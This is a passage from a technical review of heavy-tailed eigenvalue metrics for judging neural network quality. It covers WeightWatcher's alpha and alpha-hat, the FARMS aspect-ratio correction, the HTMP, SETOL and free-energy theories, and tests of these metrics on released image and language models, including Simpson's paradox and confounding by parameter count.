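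Dividing by N matters for α-hat because α-hat depends on scale. For a 4096-by-1024 noise matrix with σ = 0.02, the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW/N is about 0.0009, with a base-10 logarithm of −3.05. Without the division, the eigenvalue is 3.69 and its logarithm is 0.57. If two layers both have this largest eigenvalue, but one has α = 2 and the other α = 4, their α-hats are −6.1 and −12.2 with the division, and 1.1 and 2.3 without it. The choice therefore determines which layer looks better. Martin and Mahoney define X with the division, but the documentation for their software defines it as WᵀW.

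A change of scale may also leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Many networks apply the ReLU function between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output the same. If the first of these layers has α = 2 and the second has α = 4, their average α-hat falls by 2, although neither α changes.

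### What WeightWatcher computes

Martin's open-source tool WeightWatcher automates these calculations. According to pepy.tech's *weightwatcher* page, it has been downloaded about 600,000 times, and the latest version is 0.7.7, from February 2026. The tool fits a power law to the ESD of each layer of a model and returns a table with one row per layer. The table, documented on PyPI's *WeightWatcher* page, contains the metrics above, the fit distance D, the number of outliers beyond the MP bulk, and the distance between the layer's spectrum and that of its shuffled copy. The tool also counts the correlation traps described in the previous section.

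A summary then gives the average of each metric over layers. In one sample, the averages are α = 3.06, α-hat = 2.78, a log spectral norm of 0.89, a stable rank of 20.9 and an MP soft rank of 0.52. Multiplying the average α by the average log spectral norm gives 2.72, not the average α-hat of 2.78, because an average of products generally differs from the product of the averages.

The documentation gives these guidelines:

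- The best layers in the best networks have α close to 2.
- An average α below 2 may mean that the model is over-trained. The documentation calls this use experimental and limits it to very well trained models.
- An α above 8 usually means that the layer is close to random or that the fit failed, and Martin usually discards it.
- A power-law fit needs at least 50 eigenvalues.

Discarding large values can make a model look better than it is. Suppose eight layers have α = 3 and two nearly untrained layers have α = 12. The average is 4.8, but it drops to 3 if we discard the two layers that most need attention. Anyone reporting the average should therefore state how many layers it leaves out. The documentation also advises looking at the plots before calling a layer undertrained.

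The choice of summary also depends on which models are being compared. The tool's documentation recommends average α for models of similar depth, the log spectral norm for a coarse comparison across depths, and α-hat or the log α-norm if both depth and training settings differ. Two published values of α for the same convolutional layer may come from different calculations, because the 0.2 releases split the layer into slices and fitted each separately, whereas later releases pool the eigenvalues by default.

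### How much the estimate can move

For a true power law, the choice of threshold hardly matters, because any upper part of the tail has the same exponent. Other distributions don't have this property. For example, the MP law for a large square matrix of pure noise gives α ≈ 2.1 if we apply the Hill formula to the upper half of the eigenvalues, and α ≈ 6.5 if we apply it to the top tenth. Neither figure describes a real power law, but 2.1 is in the range for an excellent layer under WeightWatcher's guidelines.

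This explains why the two methods can seem to contradict each other. On a noise spectrum, a search for the best-fitting threshold tends to settle near the steep edge and give a large α, consistent with the warning about values above 8. A fixed k can give a small α for the same matrix. Comparing α across models therefore requires using one method throughout, and repeating the calculation with several thresholds can reveal a poor fit.

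Narrow layers add sampling error. For n independent draws from a power law, the standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√n. With α = 3, it is 0.09 for 500 tail eigenvalues and 0.28 for 50. A layer with 50 eigenvalues may have only ten in its tail, which raises the error to 0.63. These figures are rough because the eigenvalues of one matrix are not independent, but a difference of 0.3 between two small layers may be only sampling error.

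The estimator also has a limited range. Martin and Mahoney tested it on random matrices with known heavy-tailed entries and concluded that it works reasonably well only for α between about 1.5 and 3.5. Most fitted values in trained networks lie between 2 and 5. Values above 3.5 may still separate a heavy tail from a light one, but they give little reason to rank a layer at 4.2 differently from one at 4.8.

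A good fit doesn't establish that the tail is a power law. The five eigenvalues in the example fit an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, slightly better than a power law, with a log-likelihood of −8.80 compared with −8.89. The sample is too small and covers too narrow a range to tell the two apart.

Lognormal tails are harder to exclude, even in large samples. A lognormal has two parameters, and with suitable values its tail above λ_min can match a power law as closely as desired. Its best likelihood is therefore never meaningfully worse than the power law's, so the useful test is whether the extra parameter improves the fit by more than chance would. The same is true of a truncated power law, which multiplies λ^(−α) by e^(−Λλ) to make the tail eventually fall faster, because it includes the ordinary power law as the case Λ = 0.

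An ordinary fit can overestimate α if the tail bends downward, so a high α may come from either a layer with little learned structure or a strongly structured layer whose tail ends early. WeightWatcher offers truncated fits for this reason. According to its PyPI page, Λ is the useful metric for layers with a truncated α below 2.

These objections weaken claims about the mechanism behind the tail more than they weaken the use of α as a summary number. A fitted exponent can still rank similar layers consistently even if the true distribution is lognormal, but not if the layers differ in a property that changes α without any learning, such as matrix shape.

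### The aspect-ratio bias

A noise matrix that is far from square has a narrow MP spectrum, and its short upper tail gives a large α. Applying the Hill formula to the upper half of the MP law gives α ≈ 2.1 for a square matrix but α ≈ 3.8 for one with the proportions 512 by 100. Because a lower α is usually read as a sign of better training, the square matrix would appear much better trained, even though both are pure noise.

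The last layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, has exactly these dimensions when the network sorts images into 100 classes. In trained networks of this kind, Hu and colleagues found that the standard method gave the last layer a larger α than well-trained layers usually have. They also measured untrained copies of two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. All layers should have had similar α values, but some had much higher values than others, and the last layer's α rose as they widened the network.

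Their correction, called FARMS, slides a window over the weight matrix to extract overlapping submatrices with a fixed ratio of rows to columns, usually 1. It computes the eigenvalues of each submatrix, pools them and fits α to the pooled histogram. For convolutional layers, it first separates the weights by position in the filter. With this correction, the untrained layers had nearly identical values of α, and width no longer affected the result.

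Hu and colleagues also tested whether the corrected α is more useful in AlphaPruning, an existing method that uses α to decide what share of the weights to delete from each layer of a language model. They replaced AlphaPruning's α with the FARMS version and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

| Model and deletion method | Weights deleted | Perplexity with standard α | With FARMS |
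|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, SparseGPT | 70% | 18.66 | 18.53 |
| LLaMA-7B, SparseGPT | 80% | 96.02 | 79.42 |
| LLaMA-13B, smallest weights first | 70% | 2,029.20 | 413.76 |

The large improvements occur in models that deletion has badly damaged. In the first row, the gain is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which is about 0.4 to 0.5. At 80%, average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 36.63% to 37.50%. The 79.42 result was the best of 16 combinations of window size and number of windows, the worst of which gave 99.23 on the same validation text. Fourteen of the 16 improved on the standard method, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky setting, though its size partly does.

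Image classifiers showed smaller gains. TempBalance, which uses α to set a learning rate for each layer, normally leaves out layers with extreme shapes. Including them reduced VGG-19's accuracy from 74.19% to 73.22%. When Hu and colleagues included those layers with FARMS, accuracy held steady or improved. Averaged across five settings of the learning-rate range, FARMS improved accuracy over TempBalance by 0.14 to 0.32 percentage points in the four networks they tested.

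The untrained layers are the most direct evidence, because we know they should all look equally untrained. The pruning and training results show that the corrected α is a somewhat better guide for adjusting layers, but they don't establish that α measures how well a layer has learned.

Weak patterns are also harder to detect in submatrices. In the 4096-by-1024 example, a pattern must have θ above 0.905 to produce an outlier in the full matrix. If the pattern is spread evenly over the entries, a 1024-by-1024 window contains a quarter of the entries and half of the pattern's strength. The noise threshold in the window falls only to 0.64, so the original pattern must have θ above 1.28 to produce an outlier there. For 512-by-512 windows, θ must exceed 1.81. A pattern with θ = 1.5 would produce an outlier in the full matrix and in the 1024-by-1024 windows, but not in the 512-by-512 windows.

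## Theories of why heavy tails should accompany good models

A fitted exponent describes a spectrum without explaining it, so an examiner would want a reason to expect heavy tails in good models before relying on the exponent to judge an unfamiliar one. A theory has to explain why training produces heavy tails and why better models should have heavier ones. Most existing theories address only the first question.

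### Three familiar sources of heavy tails

The simplest explanation, that the weight matrix's entries are themselves heavy-tailed, usually fails for well-trained layers. A spectral tail caused by heavy-tailed entries would survive shuffling the entries, but in these layers the tail usually doesn't. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) shows a layer whose long tail disappears after shuffling, leaving an ordinary Marchenko–Pastur (MP) bulk. It also reports that trained weights almost always fit a Laplace distribution, whose tails are only exponential.

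A second explanation attributes heavy tails to the randomness of training. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Near a minimum, a step roughly multiplies a weight's distance from the minimum by a random factor a and then adds some noise. Most factors shrink the distance, but an unusual batch can enlarge it. In 1973 Harry Kesten showed that the distances in such a process can settle into a power law, whose exponent is the positive number s that makes the average of |a|^s equal to 1. Suppose a is ½ four times in five and 2 otherwise. Then s = 2, because 0.8 × ¼ + 0.2 × 4 = 1, and the chance of a distance above t falls roughly as t^(−2). If a is 2 one time in three, s drops to 1 and the tail is heavier.

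Larger learning rates and smaller batches make large factors more common. This agrees with Martin and Mahoney's finding that smaller batches gave a small AlexNet heavier-tailed spectra. But Kesten's process makes the weights themselves heavy-tailed, and trained weights are not. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, leave open whether a similar process could act on the eigenvalues alone. They add that the known version of the process seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic.

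The tail could also come from the data. Covariance matrices of large datasets often have power-law spectra, and a network might inherit them. Hodgkinson and colleagues give conditions under which a matrix of learned features has exactly the same exponent as the data. But different architectures trained on the same data have different exponents, so the data can't be the only source. The data alone also can't explain the AlexNet experiment, in which only the batch size changed. In some newer theories, the architecture can alter the exponent too, but only in specialized models.

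### The High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution

Hodgkinson and colleagues propose a fourth explanation, based on entropic regularization. They model training as a compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the random starting point. The optimizer chooses a probability distribution q over the parameters that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\text{loss}]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi),$$

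where π is the distribution at initialization, KL measures how far q has moved from it, and τ is a temperature that falls during training. They apply this separately to the last layer's weights and to the features, the numbers that the last layer receives. For a matrix M built from the features, they arrive at a density of the form

$$q(M)\propto(\det M)^{-a}\,e^{-b\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma M^{-1})}\,\pi(M),$$

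where Σ describes the correlations among the labels. They derive this form for particular cases, such as ridge regression on the last layer's inputs, and postulate it for trained feature matrices in general.

The spectrum then depends on how much structure π imposes, because structure weakens the repulsion between eigenvalues. A symmetric 2-by-2 matrix with diagonal entries p and r and off-diagonal entry s has eigenvalues that differ by √((p − r)² + 4s²). They coincide only if p = r and s = 0, so near-coincidences are rare in a random matrix. If the matrix must be diagonal, they coincide whenever p = r, and the eigenvalues no longer repel each other.

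Hodgkinson and colleagues represent intermediate cases by multiplying the joint density of N eigenvalues by |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N) for every pair, where κ sets the total repulsion. They estimate the κ that best matches several kinds of structure. The table applies their formulas to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix made of 10-by-10 blocks.

| Structure | Best-matching κ |
|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0 |
| Diagonal blocks that share eigenvectors | 0.095 |
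| Independent diagonal blocks | 9.0 |
| Eigenvectors built from two smaller matrices (Kronecker-like) | 10.1 |
| No structure beyond symmetry | 1,000 |

As the matrix grows, the spectrum approaches the MP law if κ also grows without bound. If κ stays finite, the spectrum instead approaches the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur (HTMP) distribution, which has no upper edge. The name comes from physics, where heating a gas of charged particles reduces the effect of their repulsion.

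Formulas in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) imply that the variance of the eigenvalues divided by their squared mean is γ(1 + 2/κ), where γ = M/N. For a 4096-by-1024 layer, this ratio is 0.25 under the MP law, 0.30 for κ = 10, 0.75 for κ = 1 and 5.25 for κ = 0.1. If the average eigenvalue is fixed, a smaller κ therefore means a heavier tail.

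The HTMP distribution accounts for heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed entries, which the first two explanations could not. Hodgkinson and colleagues also used it to fit the spectra of a small AlexNet trained with different batch sizes. Fitting the early phases required an infinite κ and a separate covariance matrix to produce the spikes. Fitting the later phases required a κ of 5.5 or below.

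For weight matrices, the HTMP density far from the origin behaves like x^(κ/2γ + κ/2 − 1) e^(−βx), where β sets the scale. The exponential eventually dominates, so the tail isn't a pure power law. For γ = ¼, κ = 1 and an average eigenvalue of 1, the density behaves like x^1.5 e^(−2x), whose slope on log-log axes is −2.5 at twice the average eigenvalue and −6.5 at four times the average. A power-law fit to this tail would give an α that depends on where the fit starts, so the theory doesn't predict a single α for the layer. Feature matrices, which are roughly the inverse case, do have a true power-law tail, with α = 1 + (κ/2)(1/γ − 1).

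None of this yet connects heavy tails to good models. Hodgkinson and colleagues note that their result agrees with earlier conjectures that heavier tails mean better generalization, but they call it premature to link κ precisely to generalization. In the one case where they calculate the error on new data, heavier tails are worse. For ridge regression on n examples, the error falls as n^(−ℓ[2 + (κ/2)(1/γ − 1)]), where ℓ describes how quickly the regularization shrinks as data are added. With γ = ¼, the exponent is −3.5ℓ for κ = 1 and −8ℓ for κ = 4, so the error falls faster when the features have lighter tails. This result may not carry over to images or text, because the calculation assumes that the correct answers depend equally, on average, on every feature, which leaves learned structure with little advantage.

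### SETOL and the special role of α = 2

Martin and Hinrichs try to answer the second question directly by deriving α and α-hat as measures of how much a layer contributes to accuracy. They begin with a student–teacher model from statistical physics. The teacher is a unit vector t that labels random inputs, and the student is another unit vector, s, meant to reproduce those labels. The student's expected error is 1 − s·t, which is 0 if the vectors coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular.

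In SETOL, short for "semi-empirical theory of learning", the teacher is a trained weight matrix W. The students are random matrices S whose spectra have the same general form as the teacher's. The overlap s·t becomes the matrix SᵀW/N, and the layer's squared quality is the sum of this matrix's squared entries, averaged over students. For large matrices, the average reduces to a sum over the eigenvalues in the tail,

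$$\bar Q^2=\sum_i G(\lambda_i),$$

where G is the integral of the R-transform, a function that encodes a spectrum. The formula requires no data, but the analyst has to choose a model for the R-transform.

The theory's new condition comes from a change of variables. Martin and Hinrichs replace the average over S with an average over SᵀS/N, which introduces a power of that matrix's determinant. To eliminate this factor, they require the tail eigenvalues to multiply to 1, or equivalently

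$$\sum_{i\in\text{tail}}\ln\lambda_i=0.$$

They call this the exact renormalization group (ERG) condition, by analogy with a method in physics that replaces a system's fine detail with a simpler effective description.

Suppose a layer's eigenvalues are 6, 2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying from the largest down gives 6, 12, 6, 2.4, 0.72 and 0.072. The product is closest to 1, on a log scale, after five eigenvalues, so the ERG tail starts at 0.3. In an ideal layer, the power-law fit would start at the same place. If we double every eigenvalue, the smallest product is 4.6, so no cutoff brings it near 1. Because the result depends on scale, applying the condition requires a rule for normalizing the weights.

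Martin and Hinrichs single out α = 2 partly because they find that 80–90% of layers in large, well-trained networks have α between 2 and 6, and that values below 2 are rare in the best networks. They also regard 2 as a boundary between generalizing and overfitting, because a power law with α below 2 has infinite variance. But an eigenvalue density proportional to λ^(−α) already has infinite variance for any α up to 3, and at 2 its mean becomes infinite as well. The mean eigenvalue of X equals the mean squared weight, so α = 2 is the point at which the variance of the weights would become infinite in an infinitely large matrix. In a real matrix that variance is always finite, and nothing abrupt has to happen when α passes 2.

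Much of the derivation rests on assumptions:

- The layers contribute independently, so their qualities multiply, and the activation functions between them can be ignored.
- The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and the average over students uses a high-temperature approximation.
- The directions that matter for new data lie in the tail.
- The overlap and the determinant factor vary independently. Martin and Hinrichs adopt this for mathematical convenience and have not tested it.
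- The determinant equals 1. This is a condition to be checked in each layer.

The last step, which introduces α, is even less rigorous. One choice of R-transform makes the squared quality proportional to the largest eigenvalue. To bring in α, Martin and Hinrichs set log λ_max proportional to 1/α, "just for illustrative purposes". Another choice gives a leading term proportional to α ln(λ_max/λ_min), which resembles α-hat. As written, if the two eigenvalues are fixed, this term makes quality rise with α, whereas Martin and Mahoney expect better models to have a lower α-hat.

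SETOL's testable parts don't depend on these steps. Martin and Hinrichs report that the two starting points for the tail coincide when α is near 2, both in a small three-layer network and in many released models. That pattern would be real even if the derivation failed, but agreement between two properties of a spectrum doesn't by itself show that the model is accurate.

### A free energy computed from the last layer

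Wilson and colleagues take a Bayesian approach and consider only the last layer. Let Φ hold the features of the training examples, one row per example, and Y the correct answers, with one column for each of the m outputs. The last layer predicts ΦW. Suppose we draw the weights W from a Gaussian with variance σ² and add noise with variance τ/2 to the predictions. The probability that this procedure produces Y is the marginal likelihood of the features. Its negative logarithm is the Bayes free energy, so lower is better.

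Each column of Y is then Gaussian with covariance C = σ²ΦΦᵀ + (τ/2)I, and apart from constants the free energy is

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(Y^{\top}C^{-1}Y)+\tfrac m2\log\det C.$$

Next, assume that the network fits the training data perfectly, that W is the smallest matrix that achieves this, and that the features span only m dimensions. As τ goes to zero, the first term approaches Tr(WᵀW)/(2σ²). In the second, the nonzero eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ multiply to det(YᵀY)/det(WᵀW). The labels are the same for every model trained on the same data, so det(YᵀY) cancels when we compare models. Setting λ = 1/(mσ²) and dividing by m² leaves

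$$F=\frac{\lambda}{2m}\mathrm{Tr}(W^{\top}W)-\frac1{2m}\log\det(W^{\top}W)+\frac12\log\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}.$$

Only the last layer's weights remain in the expression, without the features. The trace penalizes large weights, and the determinant penalizes weights that shrink inputs in some directions almost to zero.

The value of λ that minimizes F is m/Tr(WᵀW), or one over the average eigenvalue of WᵀW. Substituting it gives

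$$F=\frac{1+\log 2\pi}{2}+\frac12\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}.$$

For the eigenvalues 1, 1 and 4, the arithmetic mean is 2 and the geometric mean is the cube root of 4, or 1.59. Half the logarithm of their ratio is 0.116, so F = 1.419 + 0.116 ≈ 1.53.

| Eigenvalues | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.42 |
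| 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 1.59 | 1.53 |
| 1, 1, 40 | 14 | 3.42 | 2.12 |
| 0.01, 1, 4 | 1.67 | 0.34 | 2.21 |

With this λ, F measures only shape, since multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number changes both means equally. Unlike α, F also responds to the smallest eigenvalues.

### How well the free energy ranks models

Wilson and colleagues compared F with the ImageNet accuracy of the image classifiers in torchvision, a software library. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with accuracy. If a metric works, the correlation should be negative, because lower F, α and α-hat are all supposed to indicate better models.

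| Image classifiers | F | α | α-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights, without the next two groups | −0.71 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Dropout just before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.45 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Older weights for ResNet, VGG and DenseNet | 0.48 | 0.54 | −0.87 |

The correlation of −0.71 leaves out two groups in which F failed: vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and networks that use dropout just before the last layer, randomly switching off features during training. Wilson and colleagues suggest that vision transformers don't divide cleanly into features and a last layer, and that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the last layer's weights. An examiner can usually recognize both groups from the architecture and exclude them in advance, but these explanations came after the failures and need testing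 on other models.

α-hat ranked the older networks well, but its correlation has the wrong sign for the current weights, and other metrics of this kind could fail in the same way. Developers have since tuned the released weights heavily for accuracy, and Wilson and colleagues suspect that this over-regularized them.

For language models, the correlation was −0.66 across six Pythia models, tested on predicting the last word of a passage, and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models, tested on difficult multiple-choice questions. With only six models, a random ordering would give −0.66 or lower about 9% of the time and −0.77 or lower about 5% of the time. The models in each family also differ greatly in size, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters in Pythia, and parameter count might rank them just as well.

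The derivation doesn't strictly cover these language models. It applies to regression with squared error and a perfect fit, while language models predict words and usually don't fit their training data perfectly. Their last layer also has more outputs than inputs, which makes det(WᵀW) zero, so Wilson and colleagues use det(WWᵀ) instead. The theory supports comparing det(WWᵀ) only between models with the same number of features, and these models have different numbers.

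F also appeared to track test error during training, with correlations from 0.93 to 0.99 for a ResNet-50 image classifier and two Pythia models. For these curves, Wilson and colleagues fixed λ at one over the average eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error. An examiner without test data couldn't choose λ this way, and the choice also builds in some of the agreement. With λ fixed, F depends on the average eigenvalue ē through ½(λē − log ē), which is lowest at ē = 1/λ, and so at the epoch used to choose λ. If ē drifts steadily while test error falls and then rises, both curves are U-shaped with the same low point. When Wilson and colleagues recomputed λ at each epoch, the correlation became very poor for image classifiers but stayed high for Pythia, so the Pythia curves are the better evidence.

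Two further experiments limit what can be inferred from a low F. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels still showed a correlation of 0.82 between F and its loss on new data, but the level of F didn't distinguish the trained network from the untrained one. The correlation also depends on which matrix is used to compute F. In the largest Pythia model, the query and key matrices, which determine how words attend to one another, gave a strong correlation of the wrong sign in most layers.

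### Does the free energy favour heavy tails?

At the best λ, F is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, the opposite of a heavy tail. Even an untrained 4096-by-1024 matrix, with its MP spectrum, has F ≈ 1.49, lower than the value for eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 4.

Wilson and colleagues connect F to heavy tails through the HTMP distribution. They define heaviness as h = κ/β and prove that, for a given κ, F is lowest at h = 2γ/λ. But the average HTMP eigenvalue is h/(2γ), so for a given matrix shape h measures the scale of the spectrum. The theorem therefore implies that, for a given κ, F is lowest when the average eigenvalue is 1/λ. It also implies that, at this h, F keeps falling as κ rises. The relative variance, γ(1 + 2/κ), falls too, so the tail gets lighter. Within the HTMP family, F is lowest in the limit of infinite κ, where the distribution becomes the plain MP law.

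The two HTMP papers seem to disagree about κ because they hold different quantities constant. Hodgkinson and colleagues fix the average eigenvalue, so a larger κ means a lighter tail. Wilson and colleagues fix β, so a larger κ also raises the average eigenvalue and stretches the whole spectrum, which is why they call the tail heavier. During Pythia's training, κ rose while h stayed close to its best value. If the gap between zero and the smallest eigenvalue is small, as the theorem assumes, the tail became lighter relative to the average as the models improved.

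Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the MP law is optimal, but they argue that trained networks can't reach it, since random weights don't fit a complicated training set. Among the weights that do fit, F favours those whose spectrum is closest to the MP law. On this account, a good model would have a heavier tail than an untrained one, but only as heavy as fitting the data requires. Among models that fit equally well, the one with the lighter tail should be better, which reverses the usual reading of α. The correlation of 0.58 between α and accuracy in the current torchvision weights is positive, as expected on this account, though those networks differ in many ways besides their tails.

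## Comparisons across released models

Published models allow a direct test of a data-free metric because their accuracy is already known. Martin, Peng and Mahoney ran the largest such test in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020; published in *Nature Communications* in 2021). They downloaded hundreds of networks, computed spectra with WeightWatcher and compared the results with previously reported accuracies.

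### Image classifiers, one series at a time

Most of the comparisons are within a series, meaning networks that share a design and differ mainly in depth. Martin and colleagues averaged four metrics over layers: the log Frobenius norm, the log spectral norm, α-hat and the log α-norm. All four should be lower in better models. Each metric ranked five ResNets and four DenseNets perfectly within their series. On a set of 19 ResNets, α-hat had a Kendall correlation of 0.89 in the expected direction, compared with 0.79 for both the log Frobenius norm and the log spectral norm.

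The table averages the supplement's Kendall correlations across all 27 combinations of architecture and dataset, weighting each combination equally. Positive values mean the metric rises with test error, as it should.

| Metric | 13 series on ImageNet | 14 series on other datasets | All 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Frobenius norm | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Log spectral norm | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| α-hat | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

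α-hat did best on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On the other datasets it fell behind the log Frobenius norm, which requires only the sum of the squared weights and no power-law fit. It did worst on a dataset of bird photographs, with −0.33 for ResNets and −0.20 for SENets, where the Frobenius norm scored 1.00 and 0.87.

The summary in the main article is more favourable because it includes only series that have at least five models and a correlation in the expected direction. This filter would make even a useless metric look predictive. A metric that orders five models at random has a positive Kendall correlation 41% of the time, and those positive values average 0.40. Martin and colleagues also removed two EfficientNets as outliers after looking at the plots, and dropped one ResNeXt series that showed no trend with the norms. The averages in the table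 exclude these models.

### GPT, GPT-2 and a compressed ResNet

A useful metric should also flag poorly trained models. Martin and colleagues use GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, as an example of a poorly trained model because they consider its training data deficient. The smallest GPT-2 has the same number of layers but was trained on more and better text.

α-hat gets this comparison wrong. It is 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for the smallest GPT-2, followed by 9.74, 7.67 and 7.17 for the three larger versions. GPT therefore appears to be the best of the five. Many of its layers have an unusually small largest eigenvalue, which Martin and colleagues call scale collapse, and this lowers α-hat even where α is high.

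The unweighted average of α ranks the two models correctly. GPT has layers with α as high as 12, whereas no layer of the smallest GPT-2 exceeds 6. But average α barely separates the three larger GPT-2 models, at 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81. The better metric thus depends on whether the model is well trained, which is what the metric is meant to help determine. The example also covers only one pair of models, and they differ in more than their training data. OpenAI moved the normalization steps in GPT-2 and rescaled some of its initial weights, which could also affect the spectra.

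Their other example is a ResNet-20 compressed with group regularization. Accuracy fell from 91.45% to 91.02%, a difference of 43 images in a test set of 10,000. Several layers of the compressed network had unexpectedly small spectral norms, which would normally suggest a better model. Average α rose slightly, in line with the lower accuracy. However, α returned to normal values in two layers where it had been far above 6, and Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that compression improved the network. The change in accuracy is too small to settle which reading is correct.

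### A contest in which the correlation reversed

A 2020 contest on predicting generalization supplied about 150 image classifiers, including many poor ones. The organizers had trained them in groups, with networks in the same group sharing a depth but varying in batch size, weight decay and dropout. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, computed correlations within each group and across all groups.

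The table gives the average Kendall correlation with test accuracy within groups. Here a working metric should have a negative value.

| Metric | Task 1 (6 groups) | Task 2 (4 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Average α | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Log spectral norm | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| α-hat | 0.11 | −0.53 |
| Power-law fit distance D | −0.22 | −0.66 |

Within groups, more accurate networks had a lower α, as expected, but a higher spectral norm, contrary to expectation. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups in Task 2, both trends reversed, an example of Simpson's paradox.

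Six invented models show how it arises.

| Layers | α | log λ_max | α-hat | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 84% |
| 7 | 2.4 | 1.40 | 3.36 | 82% |
| 7 | 2.8 | 1.30 | 3.64 | 80% |
| 13 | 3.4 | 0.70 | 2.38 | 94% |
| 13 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 2.47 | 92% |
| 13 | 4.2 | 0.60 | 2.52 | 90% |

At either depth, accuracy falls by 5 points for each unit increase in α. But the deeper networks have both higher accuracy and higher α, so a straight line fitted to all six models rises by about 5 points per unit. The Pearson correlation is −1 within each group and 0.73 overall. Someone who used the pooled line to choose between two 7-layer networks would pick the worse one.

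The spectral norm has the opposite problem, since it rises with accuracy at each depth but is lower in the deeper networks. α-hat multiplies the two quantities and ranks all six models in this example correctly. Martin and Mahoney found that the paradox disappeared in Task 2 when they used α-hat, and they think this is why α-hat did well in the earlier survey.

Whether the repair works depends on the values of log λ_max. Suppose these were 1.9, 1.4 and 1.1 in the three shallow networks. Their α-hats would be 3.80, 3.36 and 3.08, which ranks the networks backwards. Within a group, α-hat follows α only if log λ_max changes by a smaller proportion than α does. This often failed in Task 1, where the average correlation of α-hat was 0.11, and in one group it was 0.70 in the wrong direction.

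Martin and Mahoney suspect that most Task 1 networks were overtrained, because their test accuracy dropped as training accuracy approached 100%. That may explain why α-hat failed, but someone without the data can't check training accuracy and so can't tell when to distrust it.

### From translation models to released language models

Yang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by training 360 transformers to translate German into English. They varied the number of training sentences from 160,000 to 2.56 million, along with the learning rate, width and depth. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which compares a translation with human references and is higher for better translations.

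For each of the 360 training runs, the study measured how well every metric correlated with test BLEU over the course of training. Shape metrics correlated best. The decay rate of an exponential fitted to the spectrum's tail had the highest median correlation, followed by Λ, the corresponding rate in a truncated power law. An exponential tail isn't heavy, so this result is not evidence that good training produces power laws.

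Norm-based metrics mostly tracked the generalization gap, but their correlation with test BLEU had the wrong sign. The gap can widen while a model is still improving, so a norm that grows throughout training may predict the gap well but give the better model a worse score. Reversing the metric's sign would fix this case, but Yang and colleagues point out that earlier studies found strong correlations in the other direction.

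Heavier tails went with better translation among the best-tuned models for each amount of data, but this relationship could reverse among badly tuned models. Adding models trained at very high learning rates produced another Simpson's paradox. Yang and colleagues conclude that heavy-tail metrics suit relatively well-trained models and need further development for other models.

They then tested the metrics on 51 released transformers, including eight series such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Shape metrics generally beat norms again, but none had a very strong rank correlation. Metrics based on an ordinary power law, including α, did better than those based on a truncated one, unlike in the translation experiments. The best metric for one population of models therefore may not be the best for another.

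Across a grid of 24 small BERT models with six depths and four widths, Λ correctly ranked wider models as better but incorrectly ranked shallower ones as better.

These series have only three to five models each. A random ordering of three models is correct one time in six. Random guessing would pick the best model in about 27% of the eight series, so a metric has to do much better than that before its choices count as evidence that it works.

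### Would parameter count do as well?

For the released transformers, Yang and colleagues assumed that larger and deeper models in a series are better. They checked whether each metric ranked the models in that order, instead of comparing the metrics with test scores. Parameter count produces this ranking by construction, so no spectral metric could beat it.

Martin and colleagues used reported accuracies. However, in the VGG and ResNet series they examined layer by layer, the shallowest network was the least accurate and the deepest was the most accurate, so counting layers would have identified both.

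Larger models often receive more data and computation. Size, data or computation could each change both the spectrum and accuracy. EleutherAI's Pythia models avoid part of this problem because they were all trained on the same text, but the larger ones still used more computation. Size can also change a metric without any learning. In a square matrix of pure noise, the largest eigenvalue is about four times the average, so the stable rank is about a quarter of the number of columns and doubles when the width doubles.

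One way to separate a metric from size is a partial correlation, which estimates how a metric m relates to accuracy a among models of equal size s:

$$r_{ma\cdot s}=\frac{r_{ma}-r_{ms}\,r_{sa}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ms}^2)(1-r_{sa}^2)}}.$$

Suppose a metric has a correlation of −0.85 with accuracy and −0.90 with log parameter count, and log parameter count has a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy. The partial correlation between the metric and accuracy, controlling for log parameter count, is then only 0.04. A metric that correlates strongly with accuracy may therefore add nothing to a prediction based on parameter count, which anyone can read from the weight file.

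*Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) compares spectral metrics with parameter count as predictors of robustness, meaning how little accuracy a model loses on inputs unlike its training data. It selects a separate spectral metric for each group of models. The results differ widely between groups. For one group of protein models, the spectral metric had a correlation of −0.891 when each model was left out in turn, and parameter count had 0.149. For convolutional image classifiers trained on labelled images, parameter count did better, with an absolute correlation of 0.918.

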